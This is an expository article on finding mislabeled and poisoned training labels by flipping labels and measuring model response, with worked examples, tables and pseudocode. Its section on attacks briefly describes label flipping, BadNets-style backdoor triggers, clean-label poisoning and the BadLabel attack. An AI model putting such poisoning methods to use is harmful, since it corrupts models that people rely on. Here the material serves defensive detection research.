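# Detecting label noise and poisoning in training data by perturbing labels

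## What a changed label can reveal about training data

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into classes, such as emails into spam and legitimate mail, or tissue samples into tumour and normal. It learns from a training set, in which every example pairs an input with a label. Some of those labels are wrong. *Mislabeled examples detection viewed as probing machine learning models* (George, Nodet and colleagues, 2024) describes how crowd workers misapply their guidelines, web crawlers copy whatever label a search engine returns, and experts' rules for labelling data in bulk get some examples wrong. Attackers sometimes plant wrong labels too. Checking a large dataset by hand takes too much work, so the practical problem is to produce a short list of suspect labels to recheck.

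Label perturbation is one way to get that list. The person checking the data changes one or more labels and observes how a model responds. Changing a correct label should make some measure worse, such as the quality of the model's predictions on other examples, because the original label agrees with what the model has learned from similar examples. If the original label is wrong, it conflicts with those examples, so changing it (with luck, to the right one) should improve the measure. Most of the difficulty lies in choosing what to measure and having enough compute to measure it.

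### Labels, probabilities and loss

An example's *observed label* is the label it has in the dataset, which may be wrong, and its *true label* is the one it should have. People checking the data usually have only the observed labels and perhaps a small set of *trusted examples*, whose labels someone has verified.

For each input, a neural network computes one score per class, the logit. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by their sum. Training compares the probabilities with the observed label through a loss function, most often cross-entropy, which Pickler, Kamassury and Silva (2025), in *Benchmarking noisy label detection methods*, define as minus the logarithm of the probability of the assigned class:

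loss = −ln p(observed label)

An optimiser then adjusts the network's parameters in many small steps to reduce the average loss. One pass through the whole training set is an epoch.

Suppose a half-trained model assigns a photograph of a cat probabilities of 0.90 for cat, 0.08 for dog and 0.02 for bird. The loss is −ln 0.90, or about 0.11, if the observed label is "cat", and −ln 0.08, or about 2.53, if it is "dog". Changing only the label multiplies the loss by about 24.

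The label also sets the direction in which training pushes the model. The push on each class's logit depends on the predicted probability minus the target, which is 1 for the observed label and 0 for every other class. With the label "cat", these differences are −0.10, 0.08 and 0.02, and training raises the cat logit slightly. With the label "dog", they are 0.90, −0.92 and 0.02, so training pushes the cat logit down and the dog logit up, both strongly.

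### Accidents and attacks

*Label noise* means wrong labels that arise without an attacker. The simplest form is symmetric noise, in which every wrong class is equally likely. Experimenters generate it in two easily confused ways. Some draw the new label only from the wrong classes, while others draw it from all classes, so the new label is sometimes the true one. Baygorrea and Gomes (2026) point out in *An Information Budget for Label-Noise Memorization, and What Statistical Complexity Tracks* that drawing from all classes produces fewer errors than the nominal rate. With ten classes, "40% noise" leaves about 36% of the labels wrong.

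Real labeling errors are rarely spread so evenly. In asymmetric noise, the error depends on the true class, because annotators mix up things that look alike or have overlapping names. For example, *Confident Learning* (Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang, 2019) notes that an annotator is more likely to label a leopard "jaguar" than "bathtub". It also estimates that 645 missile images in ImageNet were labeled "projectile", a broader class. Noise can also depend on the individual input, as when annotators mislabel a blurred photograph or an unusual breed more often than a typical picture of the same class.

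For some examples, it isn't clear what a "wrong" label means. If 99% of inputs like this one belong to one class and 1% to another, an example from the 1% could be a mistake or a genuine minority case. George and colleagues count a label as wrong when its true probability, given the input, falls below a chosen threshold. They concede that this definition suits some purposes badly, such as fairness work, where the rare cases are the ones that matter. Nearly every detector will have trouble with rare but correctly labeled examples because, like mislabeled ones, they have little support from the rest of the data.

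A *poisoned example* is one that an attacker has altered, in its label, its input or both, to change what the model learns. The taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, NIST (2025), separates several kinds:

- In label flipping, the attacker supplies examples with incorrect labels. Ruining a model's performance across the board this way may take a large share of the training set, but a handful of flipped examples can be enough to change the prediction for one chosen target.
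- A *backdoor* is behaviour that appears only when the input contains the attacker's trigger. In BadNets, the first such attack (2017), the attacker adds a small patch to some training images and changes their labels to a target class. The trained model then assigns any image with the patch to that class.
- In clean-label poisoning the attacker controls the inputs and not the labels. Someone might submit crafted files to a malware database, for instance, and let antivirus software label them. Backdoors exist in this form too, though they typically need more poisoned examples.

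We should not expect label perturbation to work equally well on all of these. A flipped label is wrong in the same way as an annotator's mistake, so the same tests apply. A person would see that a backdoored image with a changed label is mislabeled, but the patch predicts that label perfectly, so once the model has learned the patch, the label no longer conflicts with the model's prediction. Clean-label poison already has the correct label, so there is no better label to swap in. George and colleagues exclude poisoning from their survey, and the evidence on label noise doesn't necessarily apply to it.

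### Why the loss works early and fails later

Early in training, sorting the training set by loss and inspecting the examples at the top is a good way to find wrong labels without changing any. The cat labelled "dog", for example, has a loss of 2.53. Many methods rely on this approach. They assume the small-loss hypothesis, which *ChronoSelect* (2025) describes as the idea that examples whose loss stays small are probably labelled correctly.

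*Early-Learning Regularization Prevents Memorization of Noisy Labels* (Liu, Razavian and colleagues, 2020) explains why networks learn correct labels before memorizing wrong ones. At the start of training, the model gives every class about the same probability, so each example influences the updates about equally. Because most labels are correct, the model learns the real classes first and predicts "cat" even for cats labelled "dog". The difference between predicted probability and target then shrinks towards zero for correctly labelled examples and grows for mislabelled ones, so the mislabelled examples come to dominate the updates. A large network is flexible enough to fit them individually. Liu and colleagues proved that the same sequence occurs even in a linear classifier separating two clouds of points, provided that the number of dimensions is close to the number of examples and the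 clouds are tight enough.

A *fitted label* is one that the model has learned to predict for its own training example, whether or not the label is correct. Suppose that after fifty more epochs the model gives the cat photograph a probability of 0.99 for "dog". The loss is now 0.01, lower than the 0.11 that the correct label would have given earlier. The push has also weakened, from −0.92 to −0.01. Anything computed from the size of the loss, the confidence or the gradient (the direction and strength of the push on the parameters) now tends to make this example look like a good one.

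Baygorrea and Gomes followed the process epoch by epoch in a small network trained on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, with symmetric label noise. With 20% of the labels wrong, the network at epoch 5 predicted the true label for 96% of the corrupted examples. With 80% wrong, the figure was still 83%. This is possible because the wrong labels were spread over nine classes, so no single wrong label was as common as the right one. By epoch 200, the network had fitted 96 to 98% of the wrong labels. At 40% noise, its accuracy on new digits fell from a peak of 96.5% to 65.9% during training.

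Stopping training early and reading the loss at that point often works, but the approach has limits. Someone who receives a finished model and its data may have no early version to examine. Rare examples with correct labels also start with a high loss. And if annotators repeatedly confuse two classes, a network can learn that confusion. Li, Fan and colleagues (2026) note in *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model* that models confidently fit labels moved to a similar class.

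Networks sometimes learn wrong labels before right ones. Liu and Lu (2026), in *Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence*, trained networks on arithmetic with remainders and found that accuracy on the wrong labels rose first. They used full-batch training, in which every update averages over the whole training set, and they suggest that each wrongly labeled example can then influence the update more than each correctly labeled one. The same reversal appeared on MNIST, so it is unlikely to be specific to arithmetic. Full-batch training is unusual for large datasets, so I'd treat the early-loss rule as a good default that is still worth checking.

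### Three uses of a changed label

The most direct approach is to change the label of the suspected example. Malossini, Blanzieri and Ng (2006) did this for patients' gene-expression data in *Detecting potential labeling errors in microarrays by data perturbation*. They flipped one patient's label, retrained the classifier, and checked whether it predicted the other patients better. If it did, the original label was suspect. The test doesn't use the suspected example's own loss, but it works only if one example noticeably affects predictions for the rest, which is plausible with 49 tumour samples and much less so with 50,000 photographs.

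Malossini and colleagues also reversed the test, changing other examples' labels to check a suspect example. They left the suspect example out of training, flipped one of the remaining labels, and predicted the suspect example's class, repeating this for each possible flip. The classifier should still predict a well-supported label when one other label is wrong. If its prediction consistently disagrees with the observed label, whichever other label is flipped, the observed label may be wrong.

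Planting labels known to be wrong helps with a different problem, deciding which detector scores should earn a *flag*, the decision that an example is suspect. In *Identifying Mislabeled Data using the Area Under the Margin Ranking*, Pleiss, Zhang and colleagues (2020) moved a random portion of the training examples into an invented extra class. All of those labels are wrong by construction, so they show how wrong labels behave in this dataset and with this network. The method then flags real examples that behave as badly.

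The computation and data that each use requires depend on how the checker measures the response to a changed label. Retraining gives the actual effect of a change but takes a lot of computation. The flip tests of Malossini and colleagues need n² trainings for n examples, or 2,401 for 49 patients. With more than two classes, the checker must also choose which new label to try, and 50,000 examples in ten classes allow 450,000 single-label changes. Gradient methods avoid retraining by estimating how strongly one training example affects others. *Detecting and Rectifying Noisy Labels* (Dang, Nguyen and Inoue, 2025) describes several that score each example against a reference set, for which trusted examples are the natural choice. One of them, TracIn, also needs checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training. The label-swap audit of Li and colleagues compares an example's gradients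 under two labels, so it needs neither a reference set nor checkpoints.

| What changes | How the checker reads the response | What it takes |
|---|---|---|
| The suspect's own label | Retrain and test on the other examples (Malossini and colleagues) | n² trainings; no trusted examples |
| The suspect's own label | Estimate its effect from gradients (methods in Dang and colleagues) | A trained model and a reference set; checkpoints for TracIn |
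| The suspect's own label | Compare gradients under two labels (Li and colleagues) | The finished model and its training set |
| Other examples' labels | Retrain and predict the suspect (Malossini and colleagues) | n² trainings; no trusted examples |
| Labels planted as a reference | Compare suspects with the planted errors (Pleiss and colleagues) | Two partial trainings with the logits recorded; no trusted examples |

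### Confident learning, the usual comparison

Researchers often compare these methods with confident learning, which changes no labels. It avoids the problem of fitting by using each model to predict only examples it did not train on. Northcutt and colleagues split the data into four parts, train on three, predict the fourth, and rotate until every example has out-of-sample probabilities. They then set a threshold for each class, equal to the average probability that the models give to that class over the examples that carry its label. An example counts as belonging to another class when its probability for that class reaches the threshold. If several classes qualify, the method chooses the most probable one. For example, suppose a picture of a dog is labelled "fox", and the thresholds are 0.8 for dog and 0.6 for fox. If the held-out model gives dog 0.85 and fox 0.10, the method counts one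 dog mislabelled as a fox. Separate thresholds matter because a model may be overconfident about some classes and underconfident about others. The counts for all pairs of classes form a table, the confident joint, which is used to estimate how much noise the dataset contains and to list suspected errors. This set-up requires four extra trainings and access to the training recipe. The theory also assumes that errors depend only on the true class and not on the input, so its guarantees do not cover a dataset where most of the mistakes are on blurred pictures.

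## Flipping one label at a time and retraining

Malossini and colleagues designed their two flip tests for microarrays, which are chips that measure the activity of thousands of genes in a tissue sample. One test flips the suspect example's own label, and the other flips the labels of other examples. A microarray study might cover 7,129 genes but only 49 patients, so retraining was quick.

### Building the matrix

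Both tests rest on one table, the leave-one-out perturbed classification matrix. It applies to data with two classes. For n examples, the entry in row i and column j comes from four steps:

1. Take the observed labels and flip the label of example i.
2. Remove example j from the training set.
3. Train a classifier on the other n − 1 examples.
4. Record the class it predicts for example j.

On the diagonal (i = j), the flipped example is also the one left out, so the flip has no effect. These entries are therefore the ordinary leave-one-out predictions, which serve as the baseline.

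Malossini and colleagues illustrate this with five patients. Doctors have diagnosed patients 1 and 3 with a rare disease (D) and called patients 2, 4 and 5 healthy (H). The matrix looks like this, with a row added at the bottom to count the predictions that disagree with the diagnosis:

| Label flipped | Patient 1 (D) | Patient 2 (H) | Patient 3 (D) | Patient 4 (H) | Patient 5 (H) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
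| Patient 1 | D | D | D | H | H |
| Patient 2 | D | H | D | H | H |
| Patient 3 | D | D | D | D | H |
| Patient 4 | D | D | D | H | H |
| Patient 5 | D | D | D | H | H |
| Disagreements | 0 | 4 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

In the first row, for example, patient 1's label has become H. The classifiers still predict the observed label for everyone except patient 2, whom they now classify as sick.

### Reading down the columns

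A column holds n predictions for the same patient, nearly all of them made after a flip somewhere else. The column method, CL-stability (short for classification stability), counts the predictions that disagree with the observed label and flags the example if the count reaches

n/2 + (3/2)√n

The formula comes from imagining n independent classifiers that guess by tossing a coin. The number of wrong guesses then has a mean of n/2 and a standard deviation of √n/2, and the threshold is three standard deviations above the mean.

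The rule can't flag anyone in this example, because for n = 5 the threshold is 2.5 + 3.35, or about 5.85, and there are only five predictions to count. Even patient 2, who looks suspicious with four disagreements out of five, falls below it. A flag is possible only if n ≥ n/2 + (3/2)√n, which simplifies to √n ≥ 3. So the method needs at least nine examples, and with exactly nine, every prediction must disagree. The required share then falls gradually as n grows, to 24 of 30 predictions (80%) and 35 of 49 (71%).

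Patient 2's prediction agrees with the diagnosis only on the diagonal. Ordinary leave-one-out testing would not have flagged this patient, but flipping any other patient's label reverses the prediction. The patient's label could be wrong, or it could be correct and the patient unusual, close to the boundary between the classes. *Generalized CL-stability Algorithm for Recognition on Mislabeled and Abnormal Samples* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2008) extends the method to help separate those two cases.

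The threshold is less strict than it sounds because the classifiers in a column don't make errors independently. Any two of them learn from training sets that differ in at most two labels, so they tend to make the same mistakes. If their errors were like independent coin tosses, 24 or more of 30 classifiers would be wrong about an example only about 0.07% of the time, or roughly 0.02 false flags per dataset of 30 examples. Malossini and colleagues ran the method on artificial datasets of that size with no wrong labels, and it flagged 1.2 examples per dataset on average. The threshold is better thought of as a convenient cut-off than as a controlled error rate.

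### Reading along the rows

Row i shows how flipping example i's label affects predictions for the other examples. The row method, LOOE-sensitivity (for leave-one-out error), compares each entry in the row with the diagonal entry in the same column, skipping example i itself. It counts the predictions that the flip changes from wrong to right and those it changes from right to wrong. The method flags example i if the first count exceeds the second by a margin the user chooses, which Malossini and colleagues set at one.

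The diagonal of the five-patient matrix is D, H, D, H, H, which matches every diagnosis, so there are no errors for a flip to correct. Flipping the label of patient 1, 4 or 5 makes the prediction for patient 2 wrong and scores −1. Flipping patient 3's label makes the predictions for patients 2 and 4 wrong and scores −2. Flipping patient 2's label changes nothing and scores 0. The method flags no one, although patient 2 again stands out as the only patient whose label can change without making another prediction wrong.

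### Which reading finds planted errors

Malossini and colleagues compared the two methods using simulated corruption, in which the experimenter inserts wrong labels and so knows which ones are wrong. They generated 30 examples in two equal classes, flipped three labels at random, and repeated this 100 times for each setting. They varied how many features each example had and how many of those features were informative, meaning that they differed between the classes.

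The classifier was a linear support vector machine (SVM), which separates two classes with a flat boundary chosen to leave as wide a gap as possible on either side. One setting controls how heavily the SVM penalises training examples on the wrong side. Malossini and colleagues fixed it in advance because wrong labels could distort any attempt to tune it. Too low a penalty would cancel the effect of a flip, and too high a penalty would exaggerate it.

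In the table below, precision is the share of flags that are correct, and recall is the share of wrong labels that the method flags.

| Features | Informative | CL-stability precision | CL-stability recall | LOOE-sensitivity precision | LOOE-sensitivity recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20 | 0.88 | 0.93 | 0.30 | 0.57 |
| 200 | 20 | 0.89 | 0.95 | 0.31 | 0.55 |
| 1,000 | 20 | 0.60 | 0.74 | 0.25 | 0.59 |
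| 2,000 | 20 | 0.37 | 0.56 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| 2,000 | 100 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.04 | 0.15 |
| 2,000 | 5 | 0.11 | 0.32 | 0.11 | 0.43 |

CL-stability does well when a reasonable share of the features are informative, but badly when irrelevant features far outnumber them. With 5 informative features out of 2,000, it does no better than chance. It flagged 9.1 of the 30 examples on average, and flagging that many at random would give a precision of 0.10 and a recall of 0.30.

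LOOE-sensitivity has slightly higher recall than CL-stability in the harder settings, but only because it flags more examples. With 20 informative features out of 2,000, it flagged 10.2 examples per dataset, while CL-stability flagged 5.4.

The strangest result is in the easiest setting, with 100 informative features, where the row method's precision falls to 0.04, worse than random flagging. This is probably because the method scores predictions against the observed labels, including the wrong ones. When the classes are this easy to tell apart, the classifier gets almost every correctly labelled example right, so the only predictions left to count as errors are those for the three mislabelled examples, where it predicts the true class. A flip earns a point by making the classifier agree with one of those wrong labels. Flipping a correctly labelled example from the same true class helps do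 this, so the points go to correctly labelled examples rather than the mislabelled ones.

Malossini and colleagues suggest a more general reason why columns work better than rows. Judging an example by its column combines evidence from many different label flips, while judging it by its row relies on only one. The row contains n − 1 predictions for other examples, but they all result from the same flip. With the margin set at one, a single changed prediction can be enough to flag an example.

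### Measuring how far a prediction moves

Counting also discards a lot of information, because a flip registers only if it changes a predicted class. Suppose a model scores patients from −1 (healthy) to +1 (diseased), and flipping one label moves a diseased patient's score from −0.9 to −0.1. The score is much improved, but the predicted class is still "healthy", so the row method records no change.

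In *Methods for Labeling Error Detection in Microarrays*, Blanzieri and colleagues (2009) blamed LOOE-sensitivity's poor performance on this failure to measure a flip's effect. They replaced the count with a perturbing influence value (PIV) based on an SVM regression model, which outputs a number instead of a class, so its output can reflect small shifts. They built three detectors on the PIV: a column algorithm (CAPIV), a row algorithm (RAPIV) and a progressive version of the row algorithm (PRAPIV).

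All three outperformed LOOE-sensitivity in tests on six artificial datasets and five microarray datasets. PRAPIV, the progressive version, also achieved higher precision than CL-stability and a plain SVM while keeping recall high. The 2006 explanation must therefore be incomplete, since a row method can compete with column methods once it measures the effect of each flip more finely.

*A mislabeled sample recognition method for small sample data* (Qin, Zheng and Zhou, 2012) makes a similar change to the column method, CL-stability. It weights each flip's vote by the number of features that differ significantly between the classes after the flip, whereas CL-stability counts every vote equally. The weighted version had higher precision and recall than the original on data with planted wrong labels.

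PRAPIV still performs poorly when many labels are wrong. *An Integrated Approach for Identifying Wrongly Labelled Samples* (Leung, Chang and Hung, 2012) reports its results on datasets of 30 examples with 10,000 features, five of them informative. With four wrong labels, precision was 83% and recall 92%. With ten, precision fell to 55% and recall to 59%. Flipping one label at a time has this weakness because the other nine errors stay in the training data and distort the predictions.

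Leung and colleagues' own method, which flips no labels, reached 97% on both measures in the ten-error setting. It selects a small set of genes, flags a left-out example if three different kinds of classifier all misclassify it, removes the flagged examples and starts again. Part of the advantage may come from discarding irrelevant genes, given how much CL-stability improved with fewer irrelevant features. Malossini and colleagues had avoided gene selection because wrong labels can distort it too. Leung and colleagues reduce that risk by repeating the selection each time they leave out an example and after each round of removals.

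### Suspected errors in real tumour data

Real datasets rarely come with a list of their wrong labels, but two datasets in the 2006 paper had outside evidence about some samples. The breast cancer data contained 49 tumours labelled by whether they had oestrogen receptors, and nine of these labels were in doubt. For five tumours, a second laboratory test had contradicted the first. Three others were labelled negative but had high activity in genes that oestrogen regulates, and the ninth label was uncertain.

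The colon data contained 40 tumour samples and 22 normal ones, again with nine suspects. Most of the evidence came from a muscle index, the average activity of 17 gene fragments related to smooth muscle. Normal colon tissue should score high and tumours low, but the suspects didn't fit this pattern.

The table shows how many of these suspects each method found. The figures for PRAPIV and FOSD come from Leung and colleagues. *A Fast Algorithm for Outlier Detection in Microarray* (2011) introduces FOSD, a faster detector based on CL-stability. "Plain leave-one-out" flags every example that the unperturbed classifier gets wrong.

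| Method | Colon suspects found (of 9) | Other colon flags | Breast suspects found (of 9) | Other breast flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain leave-one-out | 7 | 4 | 5 | 2 |
| CL-stability, linear SVM | 6 | 2 | 5 | 0 |
| CL-stability, nearest neighbours | 5 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| PRAPIV | 7 | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| FOSD | 8 | 2 | 6 | none listed |

Comparing CL-stability with plain leave-one-out shows what the flips add. On the colon data, CL-stability with the SVM dropped two of leave-one-out's four extra flags but also lost one real suspect. On the breast data, it dropped both extra flags and still found five suspects. The gain in precision is modest, and on the colon data it required 3,844 trainings (62 × 62) instead of 62. With so few samples, one or two different flags would change this result.

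Some of the extra flags may be correct. CL-stability, PRAPIV and FOSD all flagged the same two normal colon samples, N2 and N28. But the three methods are related, so their agreement is weak evidence that the labels are wrong.

The nearest-neighbour version predicts each sample's class by majority vote among the three most similar samples. It did worse than the SVM version, and on a third dataset, of 72 leukaemia samples, it flagged five that the SVM version did not. Malossini and colleagues suggest that this version flags samples too readily because a flipped label has a strong influence within its own neighbourhood.

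The arithmetic doesn't support this explanation. A flip can change the prediction for a sample only if the flipped sample is one of its three neighbours, so at most three entries in a column can differ from the diagonal. If the unperturbed prediction for a breast tumour is wrong, at least 46 of the 49 entries in its column are wrong, and if it is right, at most three are wrong. The threshold of 35 falls between those numbers, so the nearest-neighbour version flags exactly the samples that plain leave-one-out would flag with the same classifier. Its weaker results must therefore come from the classifier. CL-stability can add anything to leave-one-out only when single flips can change many predictions.

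Malossini and colleagues also planted errors in the real data. They removed every sample that any earlier study had questioned, then flipped about 10% of the remaining labels. CL-stability found 91 to 92% of the flipped labels on all three datasets, with precision of 0.78 for breast, 0.62 for colon and 0.60 for leukaemia. Leung and colleagues ran a similar test of PRAPIV with six flipped labels. Its precision was about ten percentage points higher than CL-stability's, and its recall was about the same or slightly lower.

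CL-stability found over 90% of planted errors but only five or six of the nine real suspects. Random flips mostly land on typical samples, where a wrong label is obvious, whereas the real suspects were samples that laboratory tests had trouble classifying.

### Flipping the suspects back

Malossini and colleagues intended the list of suspects for an expert to recheck. As a heuristic for when no expert is available, they proposed reversing the label of every flagged sample. After this relabelling, leave-one-out accuracy rose from 0.81 to 0.89 on the colon dataset and from 0.86 to 0.96 on the breast dataset, and stayed at 0.99 on the leukaemia dataset.

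Malossini and colleagues acknowledge that these accuracies may contain a small bias, because they come from the same data that produced the flags. The bias could easily account for the whole improvement. CL-stability flags a sample because classifiers keep disagreeing with its label, so reversing the label makes them agree with it whether or not the new label is true. On the breast data, the heuristic reversed five of the 49 labels, or 10%, and accuracy rose by ten points. We would expect the same gain if those five samples were now counted as correct instead of wrong and nothing else improved. When Malossini and colleagues instead reversed the nine breast labels that outside evidence had questioned, accuracy stayed at 0.86.

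Relabelling also changes the classifier substantially. Reversing those five breast labels rotated the SVM's boundary by 61 degrees, and the corresponding relabelling of the colon data rotated it by 72 degrees. A researcher looking for the genes that distinguish the classes could get quite a different list after relabelling.

Removing suspect samples is often safer than relabelling them. Accuracy on the breast data was 0.98 after Malossini and colleagues removed the nine questioned samples, although leaving out the hardest cases also inflates that figure. Frénay and Verleysen (2014), in *Classification in the Presence of Label Noise*, cite several studies in which removal worked better than relabelling. In tumour classification, relabelling is also open to objection on medical grounds. The developers of *CanID*, a gene-expression classifier for childhood cancers, consider it less appropriate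 to correct suspect labels without a thorough pathology review, and instead tested how well their classifier tolerated wrong labels.

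## Choosing which labels to change by loss or by probability

Malossini and colleagues could try flipping every label because they had only a few dozen patients and two classes. In general, n examples in K classes allow n(K − 1) single-label changes, very few of which correct an error. For example, 50,000 examples in ten classes allow 450,000 changes. If 5,000 of the labels are wrong, only 5,000 of those changes (about 1.1%) correct an error, because each wrong label has exactly one correct replacement. Testing two changes at a time would mean trying about 101 billion pairs.

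Testing only some of the possible label changes requires choosing which examples to relabel and which new label to give each one. It helps to consider these choices separately, because a rule can be good at one and bad at the other. Here, a randomly chosen example has a one in ten chance of being mislabelled, and a random new label for a mislabelled example has a one in nine chance of being correct.

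### Random changes

The simplest rule uses no information from a model:

```
choose m examples at random
for each chosen example:
    new label = a random class other than the observed label
```

Changing labels at random is a poor way to search for errors, but it suits a checker who needs many wrong labels rather than a judgment on one suspect label. *Learning to Detect Label Errors by Making Them* (2025) uses random changes to train a detector for image datasets. Its algorithm perturbs labels at a chosen rate and repeats this to make several copies of the dataset with different errors. A second model then learns from those copies what label errors look like.

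Labels can also be chosen at random from all classes except the one most likely to be correct. Confusion training, from *Towards A Proactive ML Approach for Detecting Backdoor Poison Samples* (2022), gives some examples random labels other than the class an existing model predicts for them. It keeps redrawing these labels because the network could memorise a fixed set.

### Loss and probability give one ranking

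*Loss-guided perturbation* and *probability-guided perturbation* replace the random draws with information from a model. The names describe two families of rules rather than particular published detectors. A basic loss-guided rule is:

```
for each example:
    score = −ln p(observed label)
choose the m examples with the highest scores
for each chosen example:
    new label = the other class with the lowest −ln p
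```

The probability-guided version is:

```
for each example:
    score = p(observed label)
choose the m examples with the lowest scores
for each chosen example:
    new label = the other class with the highest p
```

For a single model and cross-entropy loss, choosing labels by loss is the same as choosing them by probability. As Pickler and colleagues point out, the loss is a strictly monotonic function of the observed label's probability p, since −ln p falls as p rises. Sorting from highest loss to lowest therefore gives the same order as sorting from lowest probability to highest. Both rules also choose the same new label. For the photograph with probabilities of 0.90 for cat, 0.08 for dog and 0.02 for bird, the losses are 0.11, 2.53 and 3.91, so both rules would change an observed label of "dog" to "cat".

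A bigger difference is whether the rule picks the new label with the lowest loss or the highest. Changing "dog" to the lowest-loss alternative, "cat", repairs the error, while changing it to the highest-loss alternative, "bird", makes things worse. Attacks tend to pick the highest-loss label, so calling a method "loss-guided" isn't very informative without specifying which of the two it picks.

The equivalence also holds only for order. Halving a probability always adds 0.69 to the loss, whether it falls from 1 to 0.5 or from 0.02 to 0.01, so losses spread out the low probabilities that matter most here. A method that clusters the scores can therefore behave differently on losses and probabilities. If the training loss isn't cross-entropy, it may not always rise as p falls. The checker can avoid this by ranking by −ln p, whatever loss trained the model.

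Other probability-based scores give different rankings from loss. Suppose there are ten classes and two examples whose observed labels each have a probability of 0.30. For the first, the model gives another class 0.60. For the second, it spreads the remaining 0.70 evenly over the other nine classes, about 0.08 each. Both have a loss of 1.20, but the second example's observed label is the model's top prediction. The logit margin, which is the largest competing logit minus the observed label's logit, is 0.69 for the first and −1.35 for the second.

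Pickler and colleagues tested both scores on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, with 20% of the labels wrong. They had each method flag as many labels as there were wrong ones, then counted the errors it missed. With pairflip noise, where all the mislabeled examples of a class get the label of one other class, ranking by the final loss missed 49% of the errors and ranking by the final margin missed 30%. With symmetric noise, the loss did slightly better, missing 13% of the errors while the margin missed 16%. The margin seems to help most when one particular class competes with the observed label.

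### Averaging over checkpoints

The two families come apart when the checker averages over several checkpoints. Consider two examples, with the probability of the observed label at two points in training:

| Example | Checkpoint 1 | Checkpoint 2 | Mean probability | Mean loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| B | 0.99 | 0.05 | 0.52 | 1.50 |

A is slightly more suspect by mean probability, and B is much more suspect by mean loss. This happens because averaging logarithms amounts to multiplying probabilities. With T checkpoints,

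mean loss = −ln (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_T)^(1/T)

The expression inside the logarithm is the geometric mean, which a single very low value can greatly lower. For B it is 0.22, while the ordinary mean is 0.52. Existing detectors use both kinds of average. Dataset Cartography ranks by mean probability, and O2U-net ranks by mean loss.

Neither mean loss nor mean probability is always better for choosing which labels to change. Pickler and colleagues found that with 20% pairflip noise on CIFAR-10, mean loss missed 15.6% of the errors and mean probability missed 8.1%. With symmetric noise at the same rate, the two were almost equal (7.5% and 7.6%). Mean probability was ahead by 0.5 to 3.1 percentage points in all four tests with real labelling errors, which used three image datasets. But on a tabular dataset of human activity measurements, mean loss missed 5.5% of the errors, compared with 8.9% for mean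 probability.

The activity network had memorised many of its wrong labels, which may be why mean loss did better there. Such a network might give a mislabelled example's observed label a probability of 0.01 at the first of ten checkpoints and 0.99 at the other nine. The mean probability would be 0.89, so the example would look less suspect than a correctly labelled one that stays at 0.85 throughout. Its mean loss would be 0.47, against 0.16 for the correct example, so mean loss would rank it as more suspect. A single very low probability raises mean loss sharply, which is a weakness if correctly labelled examples sometimes get very low probabilities too.

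The choice of checkpoints can matter as much as the choice of average. Pickler and colleagues chose the range of epochs using 5% of the training data, for which they knew which labels were wrong. On CIFAR-10 with pairflip noise, this cut the share of wrong labels that mean loss missed from 15.9% to 7.5%.

### The loss on other examples

Both families ask how well a label fits its own example. A different question is what happens to the rest of the model's predictions when that label changes. If V is a set of held-out examples, the effect of giving example i the label c is

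effect(i, c) = loss on V after the change − loss on V before it

A negative effect means the new label improves predictions. "After the change" means after retraining, or after estimating the result of retraining with less compute, so the effect can't be calculated from the model's probabilities for example i alone.

This measure can differ sharply from the example's own loss. A mislabelled photograph unlike anything else in the dataset may have a huge loss but almost no effect on V, while changing a label that fits well can have a large effect. *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning* (2025) gives an example with handwritten digits, where relabelling just two training images from 0 to 4 makes the classifier misclassify a different 0 as a 4. If those two images are ordinary zeros, neither loss nor probability would identify them.

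*Detecting labeling bias using influence functions* (2026) estimates how much each training example contributes to the loss on misclassified test examples. On chest X-rays with artificially flipped labels, the method caught almost 90% of the flipped labels at one threshold and flagged only 0.4% of the others. Scores like these depend on the held-out labels. If the annotators confused the same two classes in both the training data and V, restoring a true label could increase the measured loss.

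One compromise is to shortlist label changes by loss or probability and then measure their effect on V. With 50,000 examples in ten classes, testing the two most probable alternatives for each of 1,000 suspect examples takes 2,000 tests, whereas testing every alternative for every example takes 450,000. But a wrong label with a low loss is never shortlisted.

### Selection rules from other methods

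Researchers have published detailed rules for choosing labels to change, but often for purposes other than detection. Xu, Deng and Pang (2026), in *NCSAM*, flip labels temporarily during training to estimate how label noise distorts the updates, and then compensate for that distortion. Within each batch, their rule is:

```
for each example:
    gap = largest logit − second-largest logit
    weight = 1 / (1 + gap)
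draw a set share of the batch, with chances proportional to weight
for each drawn example:
    temporary label = the highest-logit class other than the observed label
```

The cat photograph has a gap of 2.42 and a weight of 0.29. A photograph whose top two classes have probabilities of 0.45 and 0.40 has a gap of 0.12 and a weight of 0.89, so the rule is about three times as likely to choose it as the cat photograph.

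Choosing suspects by this gap is odd because the gap doesn't depend on the observed label. The cat photograph gets the same low weight whether its label is "cat" or "dog", although "dog" is the kind of error a checker wants to find. The second half of the rule, which picks the new label, is more useful for detection. If the model disagrees with the observed label, the new label is the model's top prediction, which may well be the true one. If the model agrees, the new label is the runner-up, a plausible mistake. Xu and colleagues want plausible mistakes because they aim to imitate real noise.

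BadLabel, a 2023 label-flipping attack used to stress-test noise-robust training, instead gives a chosen example the class that fits it least, based on loss-based scores accumulated for each class over the course of training. The cat photograph would be relabeled "bird" if the probabilities stayed in the same order. Neither NCSAM nor BadLabel is a detector, and BadLabel's way of choosing labels would be bad for repairing errors.

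Choosing which items to relabel and choosing their new labels can also rely on different information. *Contrastive Adversarial Training for Robust Graph Neural Networks under Label Poisoning* (Bissessur, Bal and Muehlebach, 2026) deals with graphs, such as networks of papers that cite each other, where connected items usually belong to the same class. Its method uses a separate model to score how much each item's label clashes with its neighbours' labels, selects items whose labels clash, and gives them the label with the highest loss. The classifier trains on the altered labels so that it becomes harder to poison. The method does not select items by loss because a high loss may only mean that an item is hard to classify, and because losses keep changing as the classifier learns.

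With three or more classes, changing a wrong label to the highest-loss one will often just give the example another wrong label. With two classes there is only one alternative, so flipping a wrong label always corrects it. This may partly explain why Bissessur and colleagues find that their training implicitly cleans up some of the poisoned labels.

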